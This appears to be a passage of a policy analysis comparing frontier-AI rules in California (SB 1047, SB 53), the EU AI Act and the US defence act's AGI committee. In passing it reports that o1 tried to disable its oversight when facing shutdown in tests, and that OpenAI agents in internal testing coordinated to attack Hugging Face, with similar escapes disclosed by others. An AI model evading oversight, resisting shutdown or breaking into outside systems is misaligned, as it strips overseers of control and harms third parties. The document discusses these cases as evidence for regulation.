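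Governments can get some of that independence by paying for their own measurements. Although the British institute's figures on cyber tasks do not show when AGI will arrive, they come from people who don't sell the models. Ministers can also check next year whether the trend has continued, which they could not do with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

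## California: one bill vetoed, a narrower one signed

Britain has its own staff test frontier models, whereas California, home to many of the companies that build them, has tried to make those companies supply evidence about their models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires them to publish their precautions and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

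### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to some expensive modified versions of those models. Dean Ball criticised the computing threshold as already outdated, but a state agency could have changed it from 2027. Apart from adjustments for inflation, only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

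Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

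The vetoed bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

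Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued that society tends to wait for a technology to do harm and then lament it. Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global centre. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee responded to such criticism by saying the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

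The committee was probably right about the cost of testing and paperwork, which is small next to $100 million. Legal uncertainty was a bigger problem. The bill required "reasonable care" to prevent harms that had never happened, and a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. These objections imply that the bill covered too few models and too many uses.

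Newsom wanted the rules to take account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. That approach suits a program that screens job applicants better than it suits frontier models, because some of the dangers of frontier models arise before deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, so a rule based on deployment would not have covered them.

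Newsom's other main objection was that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, though he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. It was reasonable to want a study of where AI was heading and how fast, but experts disagree about both, and the companies held much of the evidence that might have helped. Along with SB 1047's restrictions on release, the veto blocked the audits, incident reports and safety protocols that would have given the state some of that evidence.

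Newsom also did not say how much evidence would be enough. Ball, who opposed the same bill, had at least named a capability that would change his mind.

### Evidence of harms that have not happened

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state. In June 2025 their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which set out principles for lawmakers without endorsing any bill.

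The group argued that evidence should include historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing (trying to make a system misbehave), as well as harms that have already occurred. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands future AI. The test results the group cited are more persuasive. When OpenAI's o1 was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable its oversight in 5% of tests. A later OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on another test.

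These results are close to the evidence of a trajectory that Newsom had asked for, but many came from companies that had chosen to publish them. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they were doing to address those risks.

Bommasani and colleagues considered the evidence well established for some harms, such as scams and biased decisions. The evidence for others, including AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control, was growing but inconclusive, and experts' estimates of when they might happen ranged from months to decades. The group therefore recommended laws that would produce more evidence, through disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. This is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma, since a government that isn't ready to impose strict rules can still gather evidence while it waits.

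### The comparisons with tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues used three main historical cases to argue for acting early. One was the internet, whose designers wrote its first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student released a program intended to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these became harder to fix as more people depended on the network.

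The other two cases are about secrecy. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they emphasised doubt in public. Energy companies modelled global warming fairly accurately between the 1960s and the 1980s but told the public that the science was uncertain. The group argued that independent checks on what these companies knew could have led to better policy sooner.

These cases support disclosure better than they support any view about AGI. Tobacco executives had findings to hide, but AI executives don't secretly know when AGI will arrive. A disclosure law can therefore obtain their test results but not a reliable date. The cases are also one-sided, because the warnings about smoking, the climate and internet security all proved correct. A fairer sample would include some false alarms. Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies already disclose far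 more than tobacco companies did, and the group agreed that the two industries' motives may differ.

The group also used seat belts to argue that safety rules needn't spoil a product. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the federal government took nearly a decade to require belts in new cars. Seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful. Bommasani and colleagues added that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

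### Why size is still a common threshold

The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using computing power alone, because it is a poor guide to risk and efficient training methods quickly make any fixed number obsolete. They also advised against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because a small firm like China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model.

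The group thought test results and the number of people affected were better guides, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and how widely people use it only after release. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, so a law with duties that begin before training, as SB 1047's did, needs something like a size threshold. The group suggested using computing power as a simple first filter and letting officials change both the threshold and what it measures.

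### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded an existing bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one that meets a duty of reasonable care, and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
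| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

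SB 53 also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The working group had doubts about both kinds of measure, and Newsom signed the bill despite his complaint about size. A crude threshold is easier to defend when the duties are light, because the developer of a harmless large model has to do some paperwork without having to delay its release. But a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt from most of the duties.

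The companies largely decide what goes into their safety plans. They must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries are valuable because the most capable models are usually not yet public.

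SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than they first appear. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on older, more general laws.

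### Which duties depend on when AGI arrives

Most of SB 53 is robust policy in the sense described earlier, because it would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. Safety plans let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, incident reports help other companies avoid the same mistake, and an employee who reveals a cover-up needs protection in either case.

The case for the rest of SB 1047 depended more on danger being near. If no model could cause a critical harm for another 20 years, developers would have spent those years paying for audits and shutdown systems with little benefit, under an untested legal standard. The ban on release was a partial exception because it applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would have cost developers little beyond testing while models were harmless, and restricted them more once models became dangerous. It therefore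 worked like a trigger that doesn't need a forecast, although someone would still have had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable.

Audits are useful on almost any timeline, but their value depends heavily on when they start. In July 2025, SB 53 still included annual audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits, and Illinois has since chosen 2028 for its own. On the lognormal curve used earlier, with a median wait of 10 years from mid-2026 and the middling spread, AGI has about a 15% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 3% chance of arriving before 2028. Starting two years earlier therefore matters a good deal, provided that there are enough competent auditors by 2028.

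### What the state learned in 2026

Supporters of transparency laws argue that they give governments information without imposing much of a burden. Brookings, for instance, describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without halting AI development. The evidence for this view from the law's first year is mixed.

The published safety plans soon proved useful. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's own plan called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said the company appeared not to have put them in place. The allegation is unproven, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published a plan and the law required the company to follow it. The case also gives companies a reason to write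 vaguer plans.

Incident reporting failed a much bigger test in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported.

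SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law is therefore weakest on near misses, which are the most useful incidents to learn from. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI might still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but its case would have been harder to make.

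A better definition would not have solved everything, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that reporting systems work only if companies are equipped to monitor for the events they must report. They had also found evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting elsewhere, including of reactions to vaccines.

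California learned about the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish the details. The state attorney general then subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November he sued, saying that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The working group had similarly concluded from the 1988 internet case that gaps in the rules leave much of the oversight to the courts, which act after the damage is done.

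### Too little, or too much?

Some critics think transparency laws do too little if AGI is close. In the earlier worked example, learning the arrival date after waiting 3 years cut the expected loss by about a third for the adviser with mixed views. For the adviser who thought AGI would probably arrive within 3 years, it cut the loss only from 84 to 81.5, because the information would probably come too late to use.

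California's timetable supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services will send its first annual summary of incident reports to the governor and Legislature in 2027, more than two years after the veto, and any law based on that summary would come even later.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now accepts much of this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic supported transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules could easily have missed the most important ones. He considers the risks clear enough in 2026 for binding rules, and wants governments to require testing and audits of frontier models and block the release of unsafe ones, much as they do with aircraft. The disclosure approach was supposed to prepare for those powers, and Amodei worries that governments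 are already at least a year behind.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, is more positive and calls the law a critical first step. But it recommends better outside evaluation of models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that automates AI research. Several contributors also worked on the report that inspired SB 53, so their praise for the law carries less weight than their recommendations for improving it.

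Other critics make the opposite complaint, that such laws burden companies to prevent speculative harms. This was a serious objection to SB 1047 but is a weak one to SB 53. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, companies already produce most of the required information for their own use, and they must report incidents only when they happen. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had fought SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack. The request suggests that the existing law is not a heavy burden, but it doesn't prove that a tougher one would be harmless, because large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet.

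The larger cost may fall on the government. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber incident reports. California would have far fewer AI incidents to review, but it would still need staff who can read and understand the reports.

The disclosures were a light burden partly because the state asked for so little. The incident rule required almost nothing of OpenAI in July and gave California no information. A broader definition of an incident that included near misses would fix much of this with a modest added burden, and the Legislature could adopt it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

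### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that meet the definition, and the Institute for Law & AI found it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified in any of the three states. Illinois made a more important change by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers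 from 2028. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Under California's law, outsiders can see what a company has promised but often have to guess whether it has kept the promise, which an auditor with access to the company's records could check.

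California may now go further. In December 2026, on the first day of the new legislative session, lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). But a draft federal bill would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

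## The European Union: a forecast in a speech and a threshold in a law

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 had already set a lower threshold, 10²⁵, and let the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, change it. Applying the Act does not require a forecast of AGI, but the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made one in 2025, and scientists asked her to withdraw it.

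### The forecast and its sources

In May 2025, von der Leyen (2025) said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this "already next year". Three months earlier in Paris, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she had said only that "some expect" such models within a year.

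She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its money at the start of each seven-year budget period, and less than 4% is easy to move. She said the EU should be able to respond faster because nobody can tell where innovation will lead by the end of the next period. That is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on a predicted date. If the Commission knew what AI would do and when, it could plan the spending in advance.

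The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied about three months later that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio.

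On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports. More than 200 people had signed within a week. They called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and dismissed the three executives' remarks as marketing, according to an extract in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They didn't list Bengio among her sources. He has no AI product to sell, so her citing him weakens their complaint a little. But the international report he chairs treats both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration as plausible, so it is poor support for a forecast that names a single year.

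The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply contained a link with an address associated with ChatGPT. If officials used a chatbot to find support for the forecast after the request arrived, the sources they listed may not be the ones the speechwriters relied on.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." AI can "approach human reasoning" without reaching human level, but few listeners would have noticed the difference.

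### Does it matter that the forecast was roughly right?

The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score exactly, but after AI's mathematical results in 2026, von der Leyen's date looks far better than 2050. The scientists were wrong to call the forecast inaccurate. Their objection to its sources is a separate matter, because officials have to choose a policy before they know which forecasts are right.

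One correct forecast should make officials trust company leaders somewhat more. Suppose an official initially thought the executives were equally likely to be well informed or merely promoting their products. Suppose informed executives would get a date like this right 80% of the time, and promoters 40%. A correct forecast then raises the chance that they were informed from 50% to 67%. These figures are invented, but similar ones would also produce a modest rise, because people who always say "soon" are sometimes right. Todd's scoring of many forecasts, in which company leaders were only a little too optimistic, is better evidence than this one case.

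How much the weak sources matter depends on what officials do with the forecast. A flexible budget makes sense when human-level AI could arrive in 2026 or 2050, so von der Leyen could have presented the range of expert opinion and reached the same conclusion. A government that spends heavily on data centres because it expects AGI soon has much more to lose if the forecast is wrong.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that the Commission is already making decisions of the second kind. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Shrishak and Birhane also object to the Commission's text generator, which will cost about €7 million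 over three years. This is a weaker example, because whether an office chatbot is worth buying doesn't depend on AGI. Even the data centres could pay for themselves with today's AI. To show that the forecast changed policy, critics would need to find spending that the Commission would have rejected if it had expected AGI in 2050.

In September 2026, von der Leyen again cited company leaders, this time to support slowing down. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow work on AI that improves itself, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could help them "pace the frontier". *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces that phrase to an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. Altman and Elon Musk had backed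 Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had publicly disagreed the day before the speech, so the developers were less united than she suggested.

Slowing down can cost a company money, which makes the request more believable. But Amodei also wanted an exemption from American antitrust law so that the laboratories could coordinate, and an agreement that slows everyone could benefit the companies already in the lead. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the idea, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

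### How the AI Act covers models that don't exist yet

The EU can still regulate those developers when they sell in Europe. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can't measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that one will.

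A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the category, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act has no revenue minimum, so a small company with a dangerous model isn't exempt, as it could be from most of California's SB 53.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

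- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond California's, and none of them requires agreement that AGI is near.

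### Is it an adaptive rule?

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and algorithms improve. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If both rates held from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, the largest training runs grew 125-fold, and the computing power needed to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations fell to less than 4% of the threshold. The presumption would then cover many models well behind the frontier and miss new ones as capable as those legislators had in mind.

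The Commission can change the threshold, and add other measures such as benchmark results, without a new law. The Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is fast for legislation, but at the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, models could improve a good deal in that time.

It is harder to say whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities implies, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But it should fall as algorithms improve if the Commission wants to find models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a capability remains just as dangerous after better models appear. The Commission's power to add individual models helps, but only if its staff notice them.

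The Act adapts which models it covers more than what their developers must do. The developer of a model just above the threshold has the same four duties as the developer of one trained with a thousand times as much computing power. The developer of the more dangerous model should have to do more to meet them, but the Commission judges how much more. In 2024, a group of AI scientists made a more ambitious proposal, SciTechDaily reports, in which strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that Brussels lacks clear red lines and "a credible answer" to what it would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. The Commission can legally withdraw such a system from the market, but it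 hasn't said in advance what would make it do so.

The duties also concern models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal research may fall outside them. Models can still cause harm during internal testing, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from.

Enforcement requires staff who understand the models. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission added a team of 38 in July 2026, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had to ask companies for access to their models. In May, it was still hoping for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Agence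 Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament have signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers in full, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

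Another part of the Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, or controlling a medical device. These duties have little to do with AGI, and the EU postponed them six days before the first were due to start. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If von der Leyen's forecast is right, AI will approach human reasoning before employers have to meet the Act's requirements for hiring software.

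In July 2025 the heads of 44 large European firms had asked for a longer delay, of two years, saying that unclear, overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025). They also had a practical argument, because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were late. But civil society groups replied in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry was mainly responsible for the delay in the standards. If so, the postponement sets a bad precedent, because companies that help write standards now know that working slowly can get them more time.

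In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Commission President von der Leyen (2026) said that twelve packages of simpler rules, on AI and many other subjects, would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. She also called reviving the economy the EU's "number one priority". Nobody has a comparable figure for the people whom biased hiring programs will reject before December 2027, so officials can easily give more weight to the administrative costs.

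The amendment delayed protections against ordinary discrimination but left the systemic-risk duties, which are meant to prevent catastrophe, on their original schedule. Judging by the companies' arguments, the reason seems to have been how many European firms each set of rules affected. Thousands of them use high-risk AI and would have had to pay for compliance, whereas only a few developers, mostly American and Chinese, train the largest models. Someone who thinks that fear of AGI crowds out present harms could read the delay differently, as an example of that happening.

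### The proposal for an AGI preparedness report

In December 2025 RAND Europe published *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written with the Centre for Future Generations and several universities and institutes. The paper proposes that the Commission's president order an official AGI Preparedness Report, which would give the Commission better evidence than executives' remarks. It would follow the example of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which drew much of its influence from his standing as a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. A similarly prominent author with technical credibility would lead a small team, finish within about six months and present the results to the EU's national leaders.

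Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 "or even earlier". They base this on expert judgement and on growth in computing power, data and efficiency, which they see no sign of slowing sharply before 2030. They call the range one plausible scenario and attach no probability to it. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much Europe should spend, but it is enough to justify a report, which costs little and would be useful even if AGI came later.

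They also argue that Europe is in a weak position. The Centre for Future Generations says that European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months, and that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Europe would find it politically hard to use this as leverage. The proposed report would identify which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself. Negele and colleagues accept that investing too early could be as serious a mistake as failing to secure access.

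In June 2026 Anthropic shut down its most advanced models worldwide after an American export control order, The Decoder reports. The Commission said this showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. A preparedness report ordered in December and finished in six months would have arrived that same month. It could have informed the response, but it would have come too late to reduce Europe's dependence on American models before the shutdown.

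The proposal also answers part of the scientists' complaint, because an independent team could provide the impartial evidence they had asked von der Leyen to seek, including evidence that AGI is further off than companies say. Shrishak and Birhane would probably still object, since they want policymakers to stop talking about AGI altogether. But officials who never study AGI will have little to rely on except the companies' claims when the next forecast appears.

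Von der Leyen has not adopted the idea. The AI plans in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) are the meeting with frontier laboratories, work with other countries on testing and early warning, and projects for industrial AI.

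## Congress orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI

The US Congress has ordered the military to produce an official report on preparing for AGI, an idea the European Commission has not taken up. A defence act that became law in December 2025 requires the Department of Defense to form a committee of senior officials, plan for AI that approaches or reaches AGI, and report by 31 January 2027. Congress set deadlines for this work without predicting when AGI would arrive.

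### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so legislators attach measures to it that might never get their own vote. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has gone through this act, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

The AGI committee began with U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill introduced in July 2025 by Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. It had one Democratic co-sponsor and no Republican ones, according to AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish* (2025). Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The final provision combines ideas from the Senate and House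 versions of the defence act, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both versions.

That provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), does not define AGI. It covers any AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. Negotiators also dropped Rounds's suggestion that the department consider loans and purchase commitments to pay for adopting AGI. They added a requirement that the committee meet every three months and a study of how people could override the AI.

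Leaving out the definition probably made agreement easier, because an official who thinks AGI is decades away can still plan for next year's models. But it also means that the systems the committee must consider as future AI keep changing. A model released in the summer of 2026 was still future AI in April, when the committee was due to start, but was existing AI by the autumn. The vocabulary has since become more confusing. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now calls AI in general "super intelligence".

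The law gives seats to 13 officials. The deputy secretary of defense shares the chair with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The others are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, and the chief AI officer. Their job is to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists;
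- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, including AGI;
- study how such AI would affect military networks, doctrine, training and commanders;
- produce a strategy for adopting it, with limits on misuse, an estimate of the staff and money required, and measurable goals;
- prepare defences against an adversary's advanced AI.

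The instruction to consider several time horizons suits an uncertain arrival date, since nobody on the committee has to defend a single year. But the committee could describe a fast future and a slow one in detail without specifying what evidence should make the department switch from one plan to the other, because the law does not require it to.

### Has the committee met?

The secretary of defense had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that the committee had met. He may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require the department to announce either event. The public may first learn about the committee's work from the unclassified part of the January report, which the department must publish.

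Even if the committee had started on time, it might have met only three or four times before its report deadline, Basumallik and colleagues calculate. They note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software and autonomous weapons, but that others have mainly served to show that Congress was concerned. Busy members may send subordinates, who can draft an acceptable report but can't settle a funding dispute between the Army and the Air Force.

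In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to keep up the pressure by asking for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggesting questions for the committee, most of them about China. In his letter, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI will progress rapidly or slowly, and concludes that the department should prepare for several possibilities. He also asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and whether that would give one country a lasting lead. An answer would give the committee something specific to watch for.

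### Nobody's main job

The committee was meant to make someone responsible for AGI planning, which is no one's job in most governments. Health, by contrast, has a ministry with a budget, a staff and a minister who will lose the job if the hospitals fail. AGI could affect weapons, intelligence, employment and trade, so each department can reasonably assume that another will take the lead.

Section 1535 assigns planning for AGI to 13 people who already have demanding jobs. It leaves out the department's under secretaries for policy and for personnel, although the committee has to write a policy and estimate how many people it will need. The secretary can add them. But several of Banks's questions require help from intelligence agencies outside the department, and the committee has no authority over those agencies.

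Some members of Congress wanted to make one office clearly responsible. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 would have had the secretary designate a lead office to review AI companies' safety policies and work with developers to anticipate what their systems would be able to do. A single office is easier to blame, which gives its head a reason to do the work, but it has less power than a committee of senior officials to make the armed services change their plans. The department could have a small permanent office do the analysis and the committee decide what to do about it.

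Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an amendment for the next defence act that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The initiative would define several tiers of AGI by what the systems can do, run war games, and write response plans for the crises it had rehearsed.

### Short budgets and short terms

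Section 1535 provides no money or staff for the committee, so the department has to take both from other work. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. The same act also created a team to assess the AI models the department already uses, and that team can continue until the end of 2030.

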